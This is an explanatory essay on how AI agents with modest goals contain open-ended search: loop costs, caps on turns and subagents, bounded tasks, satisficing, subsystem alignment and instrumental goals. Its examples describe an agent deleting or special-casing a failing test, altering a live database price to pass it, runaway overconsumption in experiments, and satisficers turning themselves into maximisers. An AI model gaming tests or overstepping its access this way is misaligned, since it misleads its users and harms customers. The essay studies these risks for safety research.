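# Unbounded search inside the parts of AI agents with bounded goals

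## How a modest task comes to contain an open-ended search

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task or something stops it. Many of the tasks people give agents are small, such as fixing one bug or booking one room. But a small task can contain parts that search without a built-in limit. A planner can keep listing approaches, and a loop can keep rewriting code, even though the person who set the task wanted very little. The result may be a large bill or an action far out of proportion to the request. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether the limits of a task carry over to the parts of the agent that performs it.

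### Agents, scaffolds and tokens

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, describes a model that answers one prompt and then stops, with no memory between calls. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model requests, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes this arrangement as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Hugging Face separates the scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions) from the "harness" that runs the loop, but many writers use one word for both, and "scaffold" covers both here.

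A subroutine is any part of an agent that works on a piece of the task, such as a planner or a rule for repeating failed calls. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Many subroutines search, in the broad sense that they generate candidates and keep those that score well or pass a check.

All of this costs money, because companies that run models charge by the token. A token is a piece of text, which Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates at about four characters or three quarters of an English word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Its strongest public model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*.

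The loop multiplies these charges because the scaffold usually resends the whole conversation every turn. Suppose the first call carries 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. Over *n* turns, the model reads 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) input tokens. That is 52,000 tokens for four turns and 10.9 million for a hundred, about 210 times as many tokens for 25 times the turns. At the full input price, the hundred turns cost $87. With caching, the provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. At Fable 5.2's cached rate of $0.20 per million, the same hundred turns cost roughly $4 in input.

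Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and the paper attributes most of the cost to input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a different split for a newer model, Kimi K3. With the cache supplying 96.3% of the input, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Extra turns are expensive under either split, so what ends a loop matters a good deal.

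### Making one failing test pass

Suppose the developer of a small web shop asks a coding agent to make one failing test pass. A test is a short program that checks another program. This one puts three items at £9.96 each in a basket, applies a 10 per cent discount and checks that the total is £26.89. The shop's code returns £26.88 because it rounds each discounted price before adding them up, and the right fix is perhaps one line long.

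When nothing goes wrong, a modest task takes a modest amount of work. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which the agent runs the tests, sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports success. This takes four turns, and the loop ends because the last reply contains no tool call. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the spending. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which Anthropic considers fine for well-scoped tasks but risky for open-ended ones such as "improve this codebase".

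An agent working on a task that looks well-scoped, such as fixing the failing test, often contains more than one loop, each with its own stopping condition. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found five recurring building blocks: a basic cycle of thought, tool call and observation; a cycle of generating code, testing and repairing it; planning followed by execution; repeated whole attempts; and tree search, which branches into alternative sequences of actions. Eleven of the 13 combined several of these. Such an agent might handle the basket test as follows.

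The planner first lists approaches, such as rounding once at the end, storing prices in pence, or switching to a library for decimal arithmetic. It could stop after a fixed number of them. Agentless, one of the scaffolds in Rombaut's study, generates 20 candidate fixes by default and picks one by majority vote. The planner could also set a threshold and accept the first plan that looks adequate. An instruction to find the best possible fix sets neither limit, and there is always another approach to examine. Even a threshold can fail to end the search if the planner must be certain that a fix will work and could only become certain by running the test.

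The code loop comes next, editing the program and rerunning the test until it passes. One edit may fix the rounding error. But if whoever wrote the test mistyped the expected total as £26.90, no correct calculation will return that figure, and the loop will keep editing and failing. A scaffold called Aider guards against this by capping the number of repair rounds. Without the cap, the loop ends only if the model concludes that the task is hopeless.

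Models from 2025 were often poor at recognising that they could not solve a task. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra per problem, and Kimi-K2 about two million. Bai and colleagues think it likely that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop. Harder problems would take more tokens anyway, but that alone does not explain why the increase varied so much between models given the same problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises studies in which agents also kept generating after they had a passing solution.

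Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a check for impossible goals. A user can set a goal, and after each turn a smaller model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. Claude Code clears the goal if the result is "impossible". The smaller model reads the conversation but doesn't run commands or open files, so it can detect the mistyped total only if something in the agent's output reveals it.

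The retry rule is the simplest of the subroutines. If the test fetches the discount rate from a company server and the call fails, the rule repeats the call until it succeeds. This is a degenerate search that tries the same candidate every time. It works when the server is briefly overloaded, but not if the company switched the server off last month. A few lines of ordinary software can repeat the call all night without using a token, though this takes time and adds load to the network. If the scaffold instead passes each error to the model and the model tries again, every repetition is a paid turn. When a turn fails during an interactive session with a goal, Claude Code makes up to three automatic retries after errors that tend to clear by themselves, and pauses at once after errors that a retry would only repeat.

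The agent may also start subagents, one to read the history of the pricing code and another to look for similar rounding errors. A subagent normally finishes by returning a report, but "Find similar errors" has no clear end point because the subagent can always look once more. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the default limits in Claude Code: three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 running at once, with an optional cap on each subagent's turns. There is no limit on the total number of subagents over a session. If the main agent starts three subagents, and each subagent in the first two layers starts three more, the total is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. The cap of 20 slows a tree of this size but doesn't limit the total work it does.

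Most subagents also start with only a message from the parent, not the parent's conversation. If the user said earlier that this was a two-minute job, the subagent will not know unless the parent passes that on.

### Outcome, effort and means

"Bounded" can describe the outcome that a user wants, the effort that the user allows, or the means that the user allows. The request about the basket test clearly bounds the outcome. One test should go from failing to passing, and once it passes it cannot pass any further. (The next section gives the formal definition of a bounded goal, in which effort matters as well.)

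The request sets no limit on effort, so the agent could take four turns or four thousand and still satisfy it. It also doesn't specify a method. The agent could correct the rounding, but it could also write a special case that returns £26.89 for only this basket, change the figure in the test, or delete the test and report that no failures remain. A human colleague would probably guess most of what the developer left unsaid, and a well-trained model often does too, but the request itself doesn't rule out any of these options.

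The makers of coding agents in effect advise users to fill in the missing limits. Anthropic recommends that a goal for Claude Code name a measurable end state and any constraints on the way there, such as "no other test file is modified", and suggests a clause such as "stop after 20 turns" to limit how long it runs. These cover outcome, means and effort, respectively. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* similarly says that a good goal for Codex, its coding agent, defines what to achieve, what not to change, how to check progress and when to stop. Yet the same page offers a starter prompt for completing an objective "without stopping until" Codex reaches a verifiable end state. A user who only fills in the blanks sets the outcome but doesn't limit the means or effort.

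A firm success condition can even prolong an agent's search by taking away its discretion to stop. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* presents this as an advantage of goals, since Claude no longer ends the loop early by deciding for itself what is good enough. Each time Claude tries to stop, an evaluator sends it back to work, until the condition holds or Claude reaches a number of turns set by the user. The guide therefore recommends an explicit cap, "stop after 5 tries". Without a cap, the agent could keep working indefinitely, because the precise condition that replaced its own vague judgment may never hold.

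Limits may exist even when the user sets none. The scaffold may have defaults, like the limits on subagents in Claude Code, and its permission settings may block certain tools. But developers or administrators set those limits without this particular test in mind. A cap that suits a week-long database migration is far too high for fixing a rounding error.

### Runaway consumption and extreme actions

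Two harms can follow. Runaway consumption means the agent uses far more money, time or computing power than the task is worth. An extreme action is a single step, or a short series of steps, that does damage or breaks limits out of proportion to the task.

The basket test can produce either one alone. In the version with the mistyped total, suppose the agent may edit only the pricing function, in a private copy of the code. It rewrites the function three thousand times. Every edit is harmless and easy to undo, and the developer loses only the money spent on the run. Suppose instead that the agent has the password to the shop's live database. On its second turn it finds that the test reads prices from there, and it changes the price of a real product so that the sum is £26.90. The test passes and the run costs a few cents, but customers pay the wrong price until somebody notices.

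A spending cap would have stopped the three thousand edits but not the altered price. Restricting access to the database would have prevented the altered price but not the edits. The two harms can also occur together, since a longer search has more chances to find a drastic option. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case of an extreme action, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes that left the computer unusable.

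### Search in the open and search inside the model

In each of these cases, someone could identify the search. Programmers wrote the retry rule and the repair loop, and the agent started its subagents through tool calls that the scaffold can record. If an agent writes a small script to rerun the test until it passes, someone can read that script too. Rombaut could read source code to find what limits, if any, such loops had.

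Training can also produce a model that runs an internal search that nobody wrote. In this case, called mesa-optimisation, the model weighs options against some objective and chooses those that score well. Because that objective emerges from training and nobody specifies it, it may differ from the one the developers used to train the model.

A programmer can limit a repair loop by adding a counter, but a search within a network's billions of numerical parameters has no line of code where one could be added.

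## What makes a goal bounded

A goal is bounded if, past some point, more effort cannot improve the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, calls such a goal a "task". The entry *Task (AI goal)* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has none of these limits, since an agent could always make another paperclip somewhere else, later, with more work.

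"As fully as possible" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. An agent can meet almost any goal fairly well with limited effort, but a bounded task must also leave no way to improve the result afterwards. Many requests that look limited don't meet this requirement.

### The broomstick and the cauldron

Arbital's main example comes from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it pours until the workshop floods. Suppose that Mickey sets a deadline of 1 pm and that the broomstick is an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a score (its utility), weights each score by the outcome's probability under a given policy, and follows the policy with the highest weighted sum. Let the utility be

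*U* = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and *U* = 0 otherwise.

This goal concerns one cauldron and one morning, and its maximum score is 1. The only other score is 0, so a policy's expected utility is the probability that it fills the cauldron in time.

After a few buckets the cauldron looks full. But the camera may be faulty, or the broomstick's memory of pouring may be wrong. Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, forbids giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so some doubt remains, and one more bucket would remove a little of it. With made-up figures, the broomstick's options might look like this:

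- π₁: pour until the cauldron looks full (probability of success 0.9)
- π₂: also pour an extra bucket (0.99)
- π₃: also measure the level with a stick (0.999)
- π₄: also build a second broomstick to keep watch (0.9999)

If the series continues in the same way, E[*U* | πₙ] = 1 − 10⁻ⁿ, and therefore

E[*U* | π₁] < E[*U* | π₂] < E[*U* | π₃] < … < 1.

Each policy in the series is better than the one before, and none is the best. The broomstick therefore works as hard as it can and floods the workshop.

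Cromwell's rule alone is not enough for the argument, because permanent doubt is harmless if the broomstick can do nothing to reduce it, or if every further step adds as much risk as it removes (a twentieth bucket might crack the cauldron). A simple machine would soon run out of useful precautions, but a more capable one would think of more, so the problem grows with ability.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early example of a finite problem that invites unlimited computing. He suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers, as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig recount in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. One proof would be enough, but nobody knew how much computing it would take, so another machine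 always improved the odds. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A program that maximised its odds of success would not stop once it had a proof, because it could always use one more supercomputer to recheck it.

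### Four attempts at a repair

Adding a deadline wouldn't help, because the broomstick already has one. It limits which water counts, but not how much the broomstick may do before 1 pm. With an hour left, a maximiser could spend it recruiting more broomsticks. The utility function also doesn't depend on anything that happens after the deadline, so, as Arbital points out, the broomstick could fill the cauldron on time and then destroy the world.

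The utility also has a cap. The cap keeps the broomstick from pouring water without end, as it would if it scored a point for every litre, but not from endlessly trying to make success more certain. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, makes the same point about an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, so it would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it slightly more probable that at least one car was pink.

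A threshold on expected utility works better. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims for an aspiration level instead of an optimum. A satisficing broomstick might accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It could then choose π₂, pour the extra bucket and stop. According to Arbital, this does appear to be a task, because there is no endless series of policies that each meet the criterion better than the last. The threshold has to apply to the probability of success, since the original utility function already treated every sufficiently full cauldron as equally good, and that did not help.

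But 0.95 is only a minimum, so the rule also permits flooding the whole workshop, which fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95. What the broomstick does depends on which acceptable policy it finds first. The threshold may also be out of reach if every available way of looking at the cauldron is unreliable, and the rule then gives no instruction to stop. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a satisficer and found that exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is too high. The mistyped total in the basket test has this effect on a repair loop.

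The remaining repair penalizes effort. Suppose each check of the cauldron cuts the doubt to a tenth of what it was, and the broomstick subtracts 0.0005 from its expected utility for each check.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Gain minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0895 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

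The broomstick gains slightly by making a third check but would lose by making a fourth. It is still a maximiser, but the quantity it maximises now has a peak, which it can reach with three checks. The exact penalty for each check matters little, since a penalty ten times smaller adds only one check.

The penalty for effort has to match the scale of the utility. If Mickey gives a full cauldron a utility of 1,000,000 instead of 1 and keeps the same penalty, the broomstick makes nine checks. The gains from further effort must also shrink. An agent that earns a full point for every paperclip and loses 0.0005 for making one will never stop. A penalty for effort discourages only actions that take effort. The agent that changed a real product's price in the shop's live database needed two turns and a few cents, so no sensible penalty would have deterred it.

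Working out whether a check is worth doing also takes effort, which seems to call for another calculation about that calculation, and so on. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian offered a way out of this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. For a given machine and class of environments, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run achieves a higher expected utility. Such a program may follow a crude rule like "check three times, then stop" if more sophisticated deliberation would take more effort than its benefits justified. The designer finds the program, so the agent doesn't have to reason endlessly about its own reasoning.

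Bounded optimality accounts for a machine's limits, which may differ from the limits a user wants. A bounded-optimal program for the original cauldron goal may well keep every processor busy until 1 pm unless its utility function penalises computation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's related idea of bounded rationality to current agents, and treats resource budgets, delegation and the decision to stop as ways of allocating limited resources to a goal.

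### Why a satisficer may build a maximiser

A satisficer has a further weakness, because one way to reach a threshold is to build a maximiser, or become one. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, based this argument on an inequality:

E[*U* | there is an agent maximising *U*] ≥ E[*U* | there is an agent satisficing *U*].

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximiser does at least as well on average unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer can reach its threshold, an equally able maximiser with the same utility function can too. When the direct plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, the satisficer can reach its threshold more easily by turning itself into a maximiser.

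A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected total of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

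Other commenters objected that a satisficer whose current plan already meets the threshold has no reason to change. That seems right, and it makes "want" in Armstrong's title too strong in general. The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, not that it would prefer to. Another objection was that Sally could choose a complete strategy before the toss and follow it without rewriting herself. Armstrong agreed, but concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. A third commenter suggested a utility function that gives no extra value to paperclips beyond the ninth. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The cauldron example shows how such an agent may behave.

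Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed rules against this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. His argument doesn't quite establish this, because the danger depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans and whether a maximiser is easy to build. Building one is often easy for software agents. For example, a coding agent may find it easier to write a script that tries thousands of variants of a function than to work out which is correct.

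LessWrong describes the weakness by saying that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions after examining it. It is reflectively stable if it also rejects the alternatives, and so will neither adopt a different way of deciding nor build another agent that uses one. A satisficer approves of maximisers as well as satisficers, so it may become a maximiser or build one. The change can be small, because at many steps in a program taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking any good one.

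A penalty on effort doesn't automatically close this gap. The agent might need very little effort to build a powerful optimiser, which could then work without limit and without penalty. The penalty would have to include the work of everything the agent sets in motion.

Researchers would instead like agents to use "mild optimisation", which means pursuing a goal without straining for ever smaller gains. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* requires that the agent not try so hard that it seeks out every loophole in its instructions. The agent should also be reflectively stable, so that it doesn't approve of building subagents that optimise harder. One partial proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options in a trusted set.

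*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal argument for restraint when an agent's stated goal only approximates what people want. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an approximate goal causes a catastrophe unless the stated goal contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same imperfect goal to do better than it would with no information.

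A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems argued that designers need not work out such limits by hand, because an AI could learn them by treating a request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. The reply was that success on simple tests might show only that the tests resembled the training examples. The dispute was then largely about future systems. Language models have since learned a good deal about what people consider enough, and experimenters can check whether the models act on it.

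### Keeping a quantity within a range

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple text simulations. Two of these concerned homeostasis, the way a body keeps a quantity such as its temperature within a healthy range. At each step the model read the current level and chose how much to consume, and then a random fluctuation moved the level up or down. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level strayed more than 10 from its target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of deviation. One simulation had a single level to maintain and the other had two independent levels. Each model played every simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time, and could see the full history.

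Both models largely succeeded with one level, but with two they repeatedly pushed one far past its target, often after a long stretch of sensible play. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume and finished with one level 227 above its target of 100. In the most extreme run, it increased its consumption by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 325, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. Under the scoring rule, consuming the last 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000.

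The other two simulations bear less directly on bounded goals. In one, the models harvested a renewable resource, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much while GPT-4o mini took too little. In the other, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns from each. Both models tended to put everything into one stock. With a hint in the instructions that balance is beneficial, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded, according to the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*. GPT-4o mini still failed with the hint in at least one run, giving all 10 units to a single stock from the sixth step to the end.

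Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no overall failure rate, so it is hard to say how often the models drifted. They describe the failures as systematic but add that some runs went well from start to finish. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the pattern because the failures begin at different steps and affect different levels. That is a good reason to print individual runs, but it doesn't rule out also counting the failed ones. Without that count, a reader can't tell whether the extreme run was typical.

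The result is also harder to interpret because the models were told to "optimise for the best rewards", and the scoring gave points for consumption with no upper limit. A model asked only to keep two numbers near 100 might have behaved differently. But the penalties made overconsumption a very bad way to collect points, so the models were not competently maximising their reward either.

The models may not have been maximising anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several hypotheses, including that the models learned in training to maximise by default and that they copied the pattern of their own recent answers. The extreme run fits the copying hypothesis well, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue. A later abstract of *BioBlue* offers only that hypothesis and leaves open why the failures appear only when there are two objectives. If copying is the cause, the experiments show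 unlimited consumption without unlimited search behind it, though the consumption would still be a problem for a developer.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments, and both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Related work gives some support. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that every model tested in Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending-machine business, behaved erratically in some runs. This had no clear link to how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was in use. The context window was far from full in BioBlue too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that an earlier study of simulated stock trading found agents drifting from their goals, mainly through pattern-matching, and extends that work to newer models. Neither Vending-Bench nor the stock-trading work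 tests whether a model can keep a quantity within a range.

### Bounding every part

Arbital warns that even if a designer gets the broomstick's goal exactly right, with a sound threshold and a sensible penalty for effort, the AI as a whole may still not be bounded, because every process inside it has to meet the same condition. The entry's example is a part that tries to improve the AI's memory efficiency "as far as possible". This part is scored on the memory it saves, so it has no reason to stop when the cauldron is full. There may always be another kilobyte to save by rewriting more code or searching longer for a better compression method. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore calls for an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization".

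This is difficult, as the same entry acknowledges. More resources and greater efficiency help with almost any goal, so the incentive to pursue them can arise in many parts of the agent, and a designer would have to remove it from each. A bounded version of the memory part is easy to describe: get memory use below two gigabytes, spend no more than a minute on it, and leave other programs alone. It is harder to find every part that needs such a rewrite, including those the agent creates while it works.

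A part with an unbounded goal does not always cause trouble. A memory optimiser that runs for one second and can't affect anything outside its own data will do little harm, whatever its goal. Some theorists also doubt that a part which serves a limited task would have an unbounded goal.

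## Whether a subgoal inherits the limits of the task it serves

An agent with a bounded goal has to divide up its work, and each part pursues a subgoal, such as finding similar rounding errors in a shop's code. Researchers disagree about whether the task's limits also apply to these subgoals. Some expect a part to stop taking the task into account and pursue its subgoal too far. Others think a subgoal is inherently limited because it matters only as a step towards something else.

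### The stairs and the house

In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argued that there is reason to worry. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on agents that are part of the world they reason about. They start from the claim that thinking is not a single, indivisible act. An agent that doesn't yet know how to solve a problem has to break it into smaller computations, and splitting the task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do so.

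Demski and Garrabrant next assume that a part of an agent can't easily pursue the agent's whole goal. A subgoal is useful because it makes the problem smaller, and a part that considered everything the whole agent considers would save no work. The part therefore optimises a simpler measure that usually goes along with success. This risks running into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once something optimises it hard. They ask how an agent could get a part to do a job, and not merely convince the rest of the system that it is doing so, without giving it the agent's entire set of goals.

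Their example is a house-building agent, which should not start a sub-agent whose only goal is to improve the stairs. The house may have a fixed plot and a fixed price, but the goal "make the stairs as good as possible" includes neither limit, so the sub-agent would have no reason to leave room for a kitchen.

Demski and Garrabrant want subgoals to "point back" to the main goal, so that a sub-agent designing stairs for a house-building agent cares about stairs only in the context of houses. To do this perfectly, the sub-agent would have to know the ceiling heights, the price of timber and whether the client still wants an upper floor, and weigh these as the house-builder would. It would then be a second house-building system inside the first, and the agent would have gained nothing by splitting the task. The second system would also have to divide up its own work, which raises the same problem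 again.

Even a stand-in that sounds harmless can go wrong. In the comments, Garrabrant imagined a very capable part whose only aim was to keep the agent's picture of the world accurate, and which might destroy everything surprising in the world to make it easier to predict. He thought this version unrealistic. In David Manheim's more ordinary example, a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians to learn whether a collision at 35 mph injures or kills them.

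Demski and Garrabrant thought the problem might not be very hard for parts that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI creates explicitly. They worried more about an agent that has divided a problem as far as it knows how and must rely on trial and error. Trial and error can lead to mesa-optimisation, which they doubted testing could rule out. A subagent in a present-day coding tool is largely one of the easier cases, since its parent writes the subgoal in plain language.

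### Limits without the whole goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the essay that its argument seemed to assume parts with long-term goals. He said a part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or only by "normal" strategies. When he writes a post, he just aims to write a good one and seldom thinks about his larger goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence. He wasn't sure whether this was because the goal had a built-in time limit or for some other reason. For example, that much editing might count as a new strategy, which he would judge by his overall goals.

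None of these options requires the stairs part to understand the house, but each needs something from the scaffold.

A time limit needs a counter outside the model and a rule for what happens when time runs out. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a subagent that reaches its cap on turns returns its output marked as partial, and Claude, the parent agent, can resume it. Resuming is useful when the work was nearly done, but it also lets the parent extend the limit repeatedly unless something limits the parent too. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents automatically, the prompt template includes the number of steps each subagent has left and an instruction to finish at once when five or fewer remain. This warning gives the subagent a chance to hand over its results before the counter forces it to stop.

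To restrict actions, the scaffold must keep a list of permitted tools and refuse the rest. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which searches code, has no access to the tools for writing and editing files. However, a subagent that a user defines without a tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. Permitting one broad tool can also make the list ineffective, because a general command line can change files even without the editing tool.

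A commenter called nostalgebraist had worked on a model that could only choose which items to show a user, and he thought not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. Manheim answered that a part without the full goal has a fundamental problem, however clever or simple it is. Both can be right, because a narrow output limits the damage from a badly specified goal but doesn't improve the goal. A coding subagent rarely has this protection, because people use it to change code.

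The restriction to normal strategies is the hardest to build. The scaffold would need a record of which actions are ordinary, and would have to refer anything unusual to someone who knows the wider task. Permission prompts do part of this. When a background subagent in Claude Code tries to use a tool that needs permission, the user sees a prompt that names the subagent. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a parent in one of the more permissive modes, such as the one that accepts edits automatically, overrides a stricter mode set for the subagent. Each prompt also covers only one action, so an agent could rewrite a pricing function three thousand times without any single edit looking unusual.

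### The cake and the restaurant

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that subgoals are more restrained than terminal goals, which are pursued for their own sake. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

Then the baker finds there is no cocoa powder. Getting some is an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means to the cake. Melting the oven or smashing the eggs in the rush to the supermarket would now be a problem. The instrumental goal therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other steps much harder.

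In their second example, a chef's terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will want, so he avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that other dishes might need. He also works with other chefs, so if he uses some eggs, he puts the rest where they will look for them or tells them where the eggs are.

Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish, so a chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake has a reason to leave them free for other work in the kitchen. The usual worry, known as instrumental convergence, is that an agent will seize such resources whatever its goal is. Wentworth and Lorell think the chef's restraint follows from the nature of instrumental goals and needs no "special sauce". They think it resembles corrigibility, an AI's disposition not to resist correction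 or shutdown. They suggest building an AI with no terminal goal, only instrumental goals like the chef's.

The argument is less reassuring if the final goal itself has no limits. The baker has reason to protect the oven until the cake is done, but none to pay the shopkeeper for the cocoa. A broomstick that seeks ever more certainty about its cauldron would pass that unlimited goal on to its helpers.

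The main objection in the comments on the post was that the constraints protect only those who share the final goal. The commenter who raised it argued that the other chefs work for the same restaurant, and that agents who know they share a goal will coordinate anyway. Wentworth and Lorell had themselves said that the chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. The commenter predicted that an AI without a terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for nearly anything, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals.

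The authors replied that the objection concerned subagents, while their idea concerned subgoals. Each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints that stop it from interfering with other subgoals. If much the same constraints turn up under many different final goals, an agent that obeys them will work smoothly alongside agents with other final goals as well as those that share its own. It might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but only in ways that leave them available to others. This answer depends on such shared constraints existing. The authors called their picture "hand-wavy" and hoped that research would find the constraints.

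Other commenters offered counterexamples. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation stops all the other chefs' work, but does it for the restaurant's good. One commenter recalled a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. The rest of the group saw no harm in it because no people were nearby, but the commenter thought of the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Another said the argument fails in law enforcement and warfare, where each side wants to obstruct the other. The commenter who had raised the main objection came to find the idea useful, but expected strict constraints to paralyse an agent. He preferred an agent that stops and asks a person when an action looks unusually hard to reverse.

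A subgoal inherits a task's limits if whoever pursues it knows the wider task and still treats the subgoal as a means, but either condition can fail. The cake and stairs examples therefore conflict less than they seem to. The baker holds both goals in mind and so remembers the oven while fetching the cocoa, whereas the stairs sub-agent has no information about the kitchen.

### When a means becomes an end

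Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied agents that receive a reward for means as well as ends. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell from this choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for her health. If it assumes she enjoys them, it will serve more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

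Their mathematical example has three states. The "common state" gives a reward of 0 per step, the "instrumental goal" gives −1 and the "terminal goal" gives a large reward *M*. At each step the agent chooses to move or stay. From the common state, moving reaches the instrumental goal only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, moving leads straight to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. People want the highest average reward, which the agent earns by always moving.

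The *value* of a state, *V*\*, also counts the rewards that the state leads to later. The instrumental goal has a poor reward but a high value, because *M* is one step away. Suppose the agent's actual reward function r̂ mixes the true reward *r* with this value:

r̂ = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\*.

Here β is the degree of mixing, from just above 0 to 1. Suppose *M* = 100 and ε = 1/1000. A full circuit lasts 1,002 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the common state has value 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 98.8. With β = 0.02, its mixed reward is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 98.8, or about 1. The agent earns about ten times as much of this reward by staying there as by completing circuits, so it stops one step short of the goal and never leaves. With these numbers, any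 β above about 0.011 has the same effect.

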